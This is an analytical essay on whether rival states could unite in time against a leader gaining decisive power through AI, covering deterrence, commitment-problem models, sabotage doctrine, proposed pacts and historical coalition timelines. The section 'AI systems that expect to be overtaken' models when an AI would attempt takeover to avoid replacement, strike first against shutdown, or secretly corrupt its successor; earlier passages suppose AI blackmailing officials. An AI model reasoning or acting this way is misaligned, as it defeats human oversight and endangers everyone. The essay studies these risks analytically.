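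To escape this, the leader would have to destroy a rival's arsenal before the rival could use it, or else intercept nearly every weapon after launch. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If the rival has 100 weapons and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the leader has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance that at least one survives is about one in ten.

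A perfect missile defense would not be enough either, since a rival could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities or send them into its ports by underwater drone. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. But such countermeasures take years to build, so they help only a rival that starts early. Fearon acknowledges that their speed and effectiveness would depend on politics and organization. *Against racing to AGI* expresses less confidence that deterrence would hold, because AI might locate submarines and warheads, and autonomous weapons might knock out the systems that command them.

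Another reply to Fearon is that a much more intelligent AI might find a way to win that none of its critics has thought of. Fearon calls this kind of argument Calvinball, after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He nevertheless suggests that if AI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. If AI could then brainwash or blackmail the system's operators or the country's leaders, he is not sure what anyone could do. He adds that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

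He also suggests some limits that would hold for any AI. For example, it could not know in advance which way an army would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private, and it could not reliably predict the outcome of a complicated operation that nobody has tried before.

Fearon's case is strong when the target is a nuclear arsenal and weaker when the target is the people who control it. He is right that nobody can plan against an AI that might do anything, but that does not rule out an unforeseen form of attack. He cannot answer the possibility that an AI would blackmail or brainwash officials. Human spies have long used blackmail, though brainwashing a whole government is much more speculative.

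Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that a state that used AI first could take territory from them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks that being able to disable an enemy's military networks while protecting one's own could be a great advantage, at least briefly. A leader could therefore begin with countries that lack nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally was willing to risk its own cities for them. The nuclear powers might survive, but they would have less reason to fear being next and so less reason to help. Their arsenals could stop a series of conquests partway without any coalition forming.

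### What rivals could do with their own AI

Rivals could use AI to respond faster than they can today. Even AI worse than the leader's could help them recognize the danger, agree on what to do and carry it out. How much time this would save depends on how much of the work they can leave to AI.

AI would probably help most with recognition, because it can go through far more evidence than human analysts can. In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps expects advanced AI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. But she thinks the greatest danger comes earlier, while governments are still unsure how far their rivals have got. That is also when a coalition would need to form. Better analysis also has limits, because governments keep some of their aims private and deliberately mislead each other about them, as Pozniak and Sania (2026) stress in *The Foreign Policy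 AI Evaluation Gap*. Fearon adds that an AI's forecast of a war is hard to assess, because there are no comparable events to test it on.

Few studies have tested such systems. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania also warn that allied governments may rely on the same few suppliers and so make the same mistakes at the same time. This would be especially dangerous if one of those suppliers were the company the governments needed to unite against.

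Rivals could also save time on negotiation. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system in which each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive each side's confidential information without revealing it to the others, and return with a proposal that all sides might accept. A related system would look for parties with common interests and put them in touch, which could help rivals find coalition partners.

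Diplomats have begun to try simpler tools. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes work with climate negotiators in Bonn that used AI from the company ComplexChaos. Professionals from the World Trade Organization, UNICEF and other bodies in Geneva were exploring wider uses. An OpenAI manager said the approach improved the outcome of negotiations, but OpenAI has an interest in that claim because ComplexChaos uses its models. Climate negotiators also have little in common with governments deciding whether to confront a power that might attack them.

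Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not exist yet, and it expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses will. Even with a perfect mediator, a party could sometimes gain by lying about what it wants. The tools would help the leader as well. It could use them to work out what to offer each rival for staying neutral, and perhaps reach those deals faster than the rivals could agree among themselves. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective at spreading distrust, which would make it harder for governments to act together.

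Even a good agreement may fail if the parties cannot check that everyone is keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that grave threats can lead even hostile powers to cooperate fairly quickly, as after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks, but perhaps only if they can verify each other's compliance. In these two cases, "fairly quickly" ranged from days to years. The UN Security Council ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks, while governments first signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty almost six years after the missile crisis.

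AI is difficult to inspect because civilian and military systems look so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Forethought proposes an AI auditor that would examine one side's confidential data, answer only the questions both sides have agreed on, and then delete the data. The auditor would have to be very hard to fool. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading inspection. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, wants work on AI verification to start soon because earlier arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research. In the CNAS podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026), two policy experts were still discussing in June 2026 what technology verification would require and how hard it would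 be to build.

Verification also has a limit that better technology would not remove. In the example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, an inspector could assure the weakest party that the middle one is not preparing to attack it now. But the weakest party fears what the middle one will do after they have removed the leader. No inspection can reveal that, because the middle party may not have decided yet.

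Mobilization would probably be the hardest step to shorten. AI could help a coalition plan a campaign, design weapons or defend its computer networks, but the coalition would face the same delays in factories and armies as the leader. Economic pressure could be faster. Brundage suggests that states enforce safety rules by cutting off exports of advanced chips, switching off chips remotely or imposing trade sanctions. A coalition could use the same measures against a leader that depends on its members for chips or trade, though a self-sufficient leader would be less vulnerable.

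Every step also depends on human consent. Leaders have to accept that the danger is real, legislatures may have to approve a treaty, and voters and soldiers have to accept the sacrifices involved. Suppose a coalition would normally take two years to form, and AI does half of the work ten times faster while the rest continues at human speed. The coalition then forms in just over 13 months. If the leader's research also runs ten times faster, the leader makes eleven years' worth of progress before the coalition forms, instead of the twenty it would have made in two years. Even infinitely fast AI could not cut the coalition's response time below a year unless people also sped up their half of the work.

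Governments could agree on part of their response in advance. Brundage wants any penalties for breaking AI safety rules to have clearly specified triggers, and an alliance could likewise agree on what its members would do if a leader crossed a certain line. They would then have less to debate in an emergency, although each government could still back out. But they would have to agree on the line while many of them still saw the leader as harmless and some were profiting from trade with it.

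## The case that rivals would act before anyone is defeated

In the two previous views, which differ on how much time everyone else would have, the leader moves first. A third view is that the rivals would move first, because they can see the leader growing stronger and work out what that will mean for them before anyone is defeated. They might sabotage the leader's AI, go to war, or agree on joint penalties while the leader is still too weak to defeat anyone. If so, faster progress gives rivals less time to act but a stronger reason to do so.

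### Why a declining state may fight now

War is wasteful, so two states could in principle both gain by agreeing to roughly the division it would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, written thirty years before his essay on AI and nuclear weapons, Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do this. One reason he gave, the commitment problem, is that a rising state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain.

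A simplified version of his model has two states, two periods and a prize worth 1 in each period. If the states fight in the first period, the winner keeps the prize in both. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.2 later, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, to it. To avoid war, the rising state can hand over the whole first-period prize, worth 1. But in the second period it has no reason to hand over more than 0.2, which is what the declining state could expect to win by fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, so it fights in the first period.

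A promise of slightly more than 0.4 in the second period would make peace the better choice, and if war is costly the rising state might be glad to make that promise. But its rival knows that it would have no reason to keep it. In general, fighting now beats even a full concession now when

2p − q > 1

where *p* is the declining state's chance of winning now and *q* is its chance later. With 0.7 and 0.2, the left side is 1.2. If the later chance is 0.5 instead, the left side is 0.9, and the rising state can buy peace.

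This leaves out the cost of war. If any war destroys more than a sixth of the prize, the declining state prefers peace even when its chance of winning falls to 0.2. On the other hand, two periods is a short time to enjoy a victory. Over ten periods, and with no war costs, even the weaker side would fight if its chance were about to fall from 0.4 to 0.2, because fighting is worth 4 and the best available peace is worth 2.8.

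The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzed a version in which the prize lasts indefinitely and the states care almost as much about the future as about the present. There the declining state fights if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning from one period to the next, and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 10 percent, the fall has to exceed 11 percentage points. A sudden fall of 50 points leads to war. The same fall spread evenly over ten periods need not, because the rising state can buy off its rival at each step.

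In this model, a period is the time between one bargain and the next. If AI shifts the balance of power within months and governments need years to negotiate, the whole shift may happen before they can reach a new bargain. This is the main reason to think fast AI progress could cause a conflict by itself, even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

Under Powell's condition, whether a declining state has reason to attack also depends on how much the war would destroy. If it would destroy half of the prize or more, no decline could justify attacking, because the state's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points. A nuclear war would probably be that destructive. But if a state could cripple the leader's AI with little loss and without starting a wider war, even a small expected decline would justify doing so.

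Rivals may have reason to act even if they do not expect to be attacked. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

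### Whether the leader could promise restraint

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. An AI leader could perhaps share its models or computing power, but it would then lose much of its lead.

Rivals would have less reason than usual to trust the leader's promises alone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that a state that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so its rivals would depend entirely on its goodwill. The essay gives a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain such an advantage by being the only one to develop superintelligence.

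Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, looked for ways around this problem, with the United States as the leader. An American promise of restraint would have to hold even after an enormous increase in American power made breaking it far more tempting. It would also have to hold if the government changed, or if leaders changed their minds once they had more power than ever before. Making the promise publicly may not be convincing enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Among other measures, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI systems behave.

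They are more hopeful about rivals that are uncertain. A rival will expect to be destroyed only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States will use it against the rival. If it gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three is one in eight. Some reassurance might then keep it from attacking, though a one-in-eight chance of losing one's country is not small.

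Rivals may be almost as likely to act if the leader is a private company. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A rival that fears a company's AI might therefore prepare to attack the company's government, even if that government neither owns nor controls the AI.

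### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that does not trust such promises can try to stop the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers already threaten each other in this way, whether they realize it or not. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate the others through AI, a rival disables the project before it succeeds. Since every state can expect this response, none should try to dominate the others.

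Rivals would have reason to act because the leader could use a superintelligence to dominate them, and losing control of it would also endanger them. They could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and in the worst case attack data centers or threaten a wider war.

The argument does not depend on a coalition, because a single capable rival could stop the leader. Reaching agreement is often the slowest part of a response, and a rival acting alone could skip it. Rivals could still pass the buck, though, because each would prefer that another take the risk of retaliation.

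The conditions are demanding, however. Rivals need to know roughly what the leader is doing and have a way to disable its project. The leader has to believe they would use it, and has to prefer a stalled project to a wider war. The project must also stay vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. They doubt that a leader could protect its project by building underground, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could act before it was finished. Each state also has to understand what the others' threats mean, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

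Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two examples of people who considered acting against a rising power. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, although it would have been attacking a weaker opponent. The main case of actual sabotage they cite is the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged nuclear facilities in Iran, a country without nuclear weapons. These examples suggest that governments foresee such dangers, but they are weak evidence that a government would attack a great power to prevent them.

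In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though he thinks the roles could be reversed. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay the American project by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

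The same figures give a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, and a 58 percent chance that there is no sufficiently damaging attack. These are one person's judgments, and he treats them as largely independent. They still show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and conclude that the whole sequence probably won't happen.

### Whether rivals would know when to act

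Unlike a nuclear attack, an AI project may not become dangerous at a single, unmistakable moment. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that rivals should intervene when AI systems begin to carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Delaney objects that this line is blurry, because a leader could add computing power and automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that we may already be seeing the early stages of the feedback loop, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering.

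Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to this and other criticisms. They argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But several years of small improvements inside a company are much easier to miss, or to dismiss as normal business, than the loss of a power grid, which everyone would notice. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that rivals could start with small acts of sabotage to warn the leader that it had gone too far. That helps only if rivals have noticed the improvements and the leader still has time to understand the warning.

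How long rivals would have to act depends on the speed of takeoff. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. Delaney thinks China would be most likely to act in that middle range. China may notice a much faster takeoff too late, and it has little reason to attack during a much slower one because it can expect to keep up by copying or stealing. The argument that rivals would act early is therefore strongest at speeds that might be too fast for a coalition but would still leave time for a single well-prepared state.

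Whether rivals could act in time depends on preparation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare disruptions as part of their normal work. A government with such plans ready would mainly have to recognize the danger and decide to use them.

### Whether sabotage would stop the leader

The leader might carry on despite the threat of sabotage. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues argued that the threat may not deter, because a state that halts its program to avoid sabotage loses the program anyway. It might as well continue and hope the sabotage doesn't happen. Delaney adds that the leader could move its work underground or spread it over many sites, and that it might not believe the threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

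Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even if the leader continues. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose slower and safer methods that alarm its rivals less. If it fortified its data centers and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case that threats could delay the leader, but delay is a more modest goal than deterrence. A rival might have to sabotage the leader repeatedly, and the leader would learn from each attempt how to defend itself. Even so, a six-month delay might matter a great deal to the other rivals if they used it to unite.

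The risk of nuclear war makes an attack more dangerous. Delaney thinks China would fear retaliation, especially if it attacked targets on American soil. Data centers also support the ordinary economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as the start of a larger conflict. He expects American voters to care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, which is one reason he thinks the United States would probably back down. But he acknowledges that giving in might look weak, and that hawks could win the argument.

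Rendall and colleagues weighed whether the United States or China would start a preventive war and found reasons on both sides. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the other side's program. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something as harmless-looking as a company training an AI model. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. They do not give a probability, and they think the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict.

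They also describe a less direct route to war. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The rivals would then fight before anyone had been defeated, though neither had decided to launch a preventive attack over AI.

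A leader that expects to win the race should take these risks seriously. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the same assumptions that would justify an American race to superintelligence also make a great-power war more likely. If superintelligence would be decisive, a rival that cares about its survival has good reason to stop the United States from getting it.

### Agreements made in advance

Rivals could also try to remove the danger by agreement. Whether that is in their interest depends on what they fear most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear the other's victory more, both race, even though they know the race may ruin them. This outcome is most likely when they are nearly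 level. Between these two cases, both would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other.

The model has no third country, so we can learn little about coalitions from it. One proposed pact would have the middle powers act without waiting for the United States or China. They cannot win the race themselves, and their obvious alternative is to ally with one superpower and hope that the superpower keeps control of its AI and still respects their sovereignty after winning. The pact's designers call this the "Vassal's Wager" and consider it a bad bet for most countries.

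Under the pact, members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls and targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then complete economic isolation. Members would treat the most dangerous research as an armed attack, so that they could claim a right to use force in self-defense. They would impose every penalty together, which would spread the harm from any retaliation among them.

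The pact would take effect only once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population, so the first countries to sign would not have to confront a superpower almost alone. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying outside would grow. Each superpower might eventually decide that it could hurt the other most by joining.

At its minimum size, though, the coalition could leave out countries that produce up to 80 percent of the world's output, including the superpower itself, and the superpower would be free to trade with the others. The coalition's strength would depend more on which countries joined than on how many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, similarly argues that, under its own proposals, a coalition can be effective without every country if it controls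 advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing.

The countries that matter most may also be the easiest to pressure. Taiwan, for example, makes many of the chips but relies heavily on the United States for its security. The United States could threaten or reward members one at a time until enough of them left, without having to take on the whole coalition. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the members together, but they would also discourage governments from joining. The pact's designers accept that it would need governments deeply convinced of the danger, whether they fear extinction or permanent domination by a superpower.

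A pact among middle powers would also have to come early. Trade pressure might work while superintelligence still seems distant. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept even complete isolation for a while for a chance at total victory. The middle powers could then need force to uphold the pact, and they are poorly placed to use it against a nuclear superpower.

MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), mainly addresses the risk of AI escaping human control. Such an AI might wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals, or deliberately, to stop people from building competitors. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research. Because the agreement would bar both countries from building superintelligence,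 neither would have to trust the other to use it kindly.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this to a wartime alliance between rivals who face a greater enemy. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, for example, despite their hostility. MIRI argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some governments and companies would find the promise of unlimited power too tempting. The members would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence, and they might have to accept large costs to do it. (At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output.)

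MIRI acknowledges that the threat may not seem clear, external or even possible to defeat, though it expects the threat to become clearer with time. Its seven historical examples show that bitter rivals can cooperate, but in all of them the common enemy had already attacked somebody when the coalition formed. This also weakens the comparison, because a coalition against superintelligence would have to act on a forecast.

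### AI systems that expect to be overtaken

The strong party might also be an AI system acting for itself, and then both sides could have a reason to act early. Rendall and colleagues describe a case where people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Fearon's article has a similar example with two gunslingers. Each would prefer a peaceful life to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can safely trust the other.

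An AI could also face the problem of a declining state, because developers keep building better systems and the next one may want something different. If the AI waits to act, a successor could replace it or become too strong to resist. Many stories about AI takeover assume instead that a system with hostile goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win.

Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over if it tries today. Waiting a year would raise its chance to 50 percent, but it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a successor will overtake it first. Waiting therefore gives it only a 5 percent chance, so it acts today, although it will probably fail. If the risk of being overtaken were 50 percent, waiting would give it a 25 percent chance, so it would wait.

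A failed attempt could give people the warning they need before anything irreversible happens. They might tighten security, stop training new systems, or finally agree on a treaty. This would make it harder for any other AI with similar plans to succeed.

We can't count on an AI that faces replacement to attempt a takeover early, or on people to learn enough from a failed attempt. The AI might expect its successor to share its goals, so it would lose little by waiting. It might instead try to delay or corrupt the successor, and nobody might notice. If it did attempt a takeover and failed, people might fix only that system. If ten systems in a row each tried with a 10 percent chance of success, and nobody made later attempts harder, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent.

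Faster progress may also bring a first failed attempt earlier. If a better system arrives every few months, an AI has more reason to act while it is still weak. But people would then have only a few months to react before the next system was ready.

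## How long past conquerors took between victims, and how long coalitions took to form

The examples so far gave a coalition two years to form, which was only an assumption. Five conquerors fought enough separate wars for us to compare how fast they moved with how fast other states tried to unite against them: the Chinese state of Qin, Louis XIV of France, Napoleon, Prussia under Otto von Bismarck, and Nazi Germany.

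A coalition's response time depends on what counts as a response. Rivals usually begin with a formal pledge, meaning a treaty or a public promise to fight. They have a force that can stop the conqueror from expanding only later, if at all. The table gives the time from an event that alarmed other states to each of these steps. Napoleon appears twice because the allies responded much faster to his return in 1815 than they had before.

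| Conqueror | Interval between victims | Alarming event | Time to a formal pledge | Time to a force able to stop the conqueror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 1 to 3 years | Fall of Han, 230 BC | No pledge | Never |
| Louis XIV | About 3 to 4 years | Invasion of the Spanish Netherlands, May 1667 | 8 months | 22 years |
| Napoleon, 1805–1813 | 10 months, then 8 months | Battle of Austerlitz, December 1805 | Just under 8 months | 7 years 8 months |
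| Napoleon, 1815 | No victim | Landing in France, 1 March 1815 | 24 days | 3½ months |
| Prussia | 19 months, then almost 4 years | Defeat of Austria, July 1866 | No pledge | Never |
| Germany, 1938–1941 | 1 to 9½ months | Occupation of Prague, 15 March 1939 | 16 days | 2 years 9 months |

### Qin

In 230 BC China had seven large states, and Qin, in the west, was the strongest. A chronology hosted by San José State University dates the fall of the other six: Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi, which surrendered, in 221. The gaps between conquests were two, three, two, one and one years. Chu resisted hardest, destroying an invading army of about 200,000 before Qin came back with about 600,000.

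The victims formed no general coalition during those nine years. After Zhao fell, an adviser in Yan proposed an alliance with Qi, Chu and what was left of Zhao. Yan's crown prince preferred to send an assassin to kill the king of Qin. The assassin failed in 227 BC, and Qin took Yan's capital the next year.

Earlier generations had done much better at uniting against Qin. In *Balancing in Ancient China*, the political scientist Qi Haixia lists eight coalitions between 318 and 241 BC and counts four of them as successful. Qin's rivals had been uniting about once a decade, but the last coalition on the list failed in 241 BC, eleven years before Han fell.

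States that joined a coalition did not always fight. Five joined the first one, in 318 BC, but two of them sent no troops.

### Louis XIV and Napoleon

Louis XIV mostly took provinces and fortresses from his neighbors rather than conquering them outright, so his victims could fight again. In May 1667 he invaded the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium. Eight months later England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden formed the Triple Alliance to make him stop. He made peace in May 1668 and kept a dozen towns, including Lille.

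Louis spent most of the next four years breaking up that alliance. England fought on his side when he attacked the Dutch in April 1672. Within about a month, Brandenburg, a German state, promised the Dutch an army, but its troops achieved little and it made peace with Louis in June 1673. The Dutch held out largely by flooding their own land. Spain and the Habsburg emperor in Vienna formed a broader alliance with them in August 1673, and in November the allies captured Bonn, threatening French supply lines. Louis then withdrew from most of the Dutch Republic.

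Saving the Dutch had taken 19 months, but Louis kept expanding. The peace treaties of 1678 and 1679 gave him the Spanish province of Franche-Comté. He seized Strasbourg in 1681, and in September 1688, four years after agreeing to a truce, he attacked across the Rhine. The Dutch leader, William of Orange, became king of England in February 1689. The emperor and the Dutch signed the Grand Alliance that May, and England joined by the end of the year. This coalition fought Louis to a standstill, and in 1697 he gave back much of what he had taken since 1679, though he kept Strasbourg.

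The table therefore gives 22 years for Louis, from his first invasion to the Grand Alliance. The 19 months would be a reasonable alternative if the question were only how long it took to rescue one victim.

Napoleon moved much faster, against rivals who had already allied. Britain and Russia signed a treaty in April 1805, and Austria joined them in August. Napoleon marched his army from the Channel coast to southern Germany and surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm. The Austrians surrendered in October, before the main Russian forces could reach them.

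Prussia almost joined as well. On 3 November it promised to enter the war if Napoleon did not accept its terms by about the middle of December, which was a short deadline by the standards of diplomacy. But he defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz on 2 December, about two weeks before the deadline, and on 15 December Prussia signed a treaty with him instead.

The same thing happened to Prussia the next year. It exchanged secret promises of support with Russia in July 1806. Napoleon invaded on 8 October and destroyed most of the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt six days later, while the Russians were still too far away to help. He then beat the Russians at Friedland on 14 June 1807. Austria fought him again in 1809, with British support but no help from Prussia or Russia, and lost within three months.

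The coalition that finally stopped Napoleon formed after he had lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. World History Encyclopedia's *War of the Sixth Coalition* says local authorities in East Prussia took up arms when the Russians arrived in January 1813. The Prussian king reluctantly allied with Russia on 28 February, and both countries promised not to negotiate with Napoleon separately. Britain, which had been at war with France since 1803, paid for much of the effort. Austria joined in August. For the first time since the wars with revolutionary France began in 1792, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia were all fighting France at once. They won at Leipzig in October and entered Paris in March 1814.

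This coalition took five and a half months to assemble, counting from the Russo-Prussian treaty, or seven years and eight months, counting from Austerlitz. The longer figure is the better guide for rivals who face a conqueror at full strength, because the shorter one starts after Napoleon had already suffered a disaster.

### Prussia and Germany

Bismarck's Prussia fought three wars in seven years. In 1864 it and Austria attacked Denmark, and the three countries made peace that October. Nineteen months later, in June 1866, Prussia went to war with Austria. It defeated Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July, less than three weeks after its troops first crossed the borders of Austria's German allies. France declared war on Prussia in July 1870, almost four years after Prussia made peace with Austria, and lost its emperor and a large army at Sedan about six weeks later.

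Austria helped Prussia defeat Denmark in 1864, then lost a war to Prussia itself in 1866. France stayed out of that war and was defeated in the next one, which began in 1870. France, Austria and Italy had discussed an alliance between 1868 and 1870, but got no further than friendly letters between their rulers. A treaty might not have saved France, because an ally that started to mobilize when the war broke out would have had only six weeks to intervene before the French defeat at Sedan.

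Nazi Germany left its neighbors less time between attacks. It occupied Austria in March 1938, the Sudetenland (the mainly German-speaking border areas of Czechoslovakia) in October, and Prague in March 1939. It invaded Poland in September 1939, Denmark and Norway in April 1940, and France and the Low Countries in May. It attacked Yugoslavia and Greece in April 1941 and the Soviet Union in June. The longest pause was the nine and a half months between the French armistice and the attack on Yugoslavia and Greece. The shortest was the month between the attacks on Norway and France, and Norway was still fighting when Germany attacked France.

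Britain responded quickly to the occupation of Prague. German troops entered the city on 15 March 1939. On 31 March, 16 days later, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that Britain and France would support Poland if it had to fight for its independence. But Britain had a small army and did not announce conscription until late April. It signed a full treaty with Poland on 25 August, a week before Germany invaded. Britain and France declared war on 3 September. The French army advanced a few miles into Germany and then withdrew. The last large Polish force surrendered on 6 October.

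In spring 1939 several governments had tried to build a stronger coalition. According to the Russian Presidential Library's *1939*, the Soviet Union proposed a conference in March with Britain, France, Poland, Romania and Turkey. Britain responded by proposing a four-power declaration promising that the signatories would consult each other if someone attacked. The plan failed, partly because Poland did not want to work with the Soviet Union.

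In April the Soviet Union proposed a military alliance with Britain and France. The historian Daniel Hucker finds that British and French public opinion, at least as the newspapers presented it, demanded such an alliance from late April to early June, and that this pressure nearly produced one. Military talks began only on 12 August and soon stalled. All three governments could see that Germany was dangerous, but four months of talks produced no alliance, and on 23 August the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead.

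The coalition that won the war was complete only in December 1941, when Germany declared war on the United States. This was about 1,000 days after Germany occupied Prague, and Germany had overrun nine more countries in the meantime. The Soviet army had begun to drive the Germans back from Moscow a few days before the declaration. The Soviet Union joined the coalition only when Germany attacked it, and the United States only after Japan attacked it.

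Assembling a force that could stop Germany took more than 60 times as long as making the first pledge. The ratio was about 33 for Louis XIV and about 12 for Napoleon after Austerlitz. The first pledge came within eight months in all three cases. The timing of pledges overstates how quickly states respond to danger, because the armies that the victims needed came years later or were too weak when they came.

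These coalitions had years to form only because the conqueror could not defeat everyone in the meantime. Napoleon and Hitler both overran most of continental Europe but could not cross the English Channel, and both lost huge armies in Russia. Qi Haixia thinks France would have dominated Europe if Britain had not kept opposing it and paying others to do the same. No Chinese state did this against Qin. The state of Qi was best placed to, because it was powerful and at the opposite edge of the Chinese world, but it stayed out of the later coalitions. A slow coalition can therefore succeed if at least one strong member is very hard to reach.

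### The return of Napoleon in 1815

In 1815 the allies took less than four weeks to unite against Napoleon and less than four months to defeat him. He had given up his throne in April 1814 and gone into exile on Elba, an island off the Italian coast. He left Elba on 26 February 1815 with about 1,000 men and landed in southern France on 1 March. The news reached Vienna around 7 March.

The governments that had defeated Napoleon had been negotiating a new map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna since the previous autumn, so they did not need to send envoys to each other's capitals or wait weeks for replies. On 13 March, six days after hearing of his escape from Elba, they declared him an outlaw. According to FutureLearn's *Battle of Waterloo*, the Duke of Wellington, who represented Britain, sent a copy of the declaration to a British officer in Paris the next day so that the French authorities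 would know the legal basis for war.

Napoleon was still on the road to Paris when Marshal Ney joined him on 14 March with 6,000 soldiers, according to Age of Revolution's *Timeline of the 100 Days*. Ney had promised King Louis XVIII to bring Napoleon back in an iron cage. Napoleon entered Paris on 20 March. The allies had started drafting a treaty two days earlier, and they agreed on it on 25 March, 27 days after he left Elba. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised 150,000 troops, though Age of Revolution dates that promise to 17 March, before the treaty.

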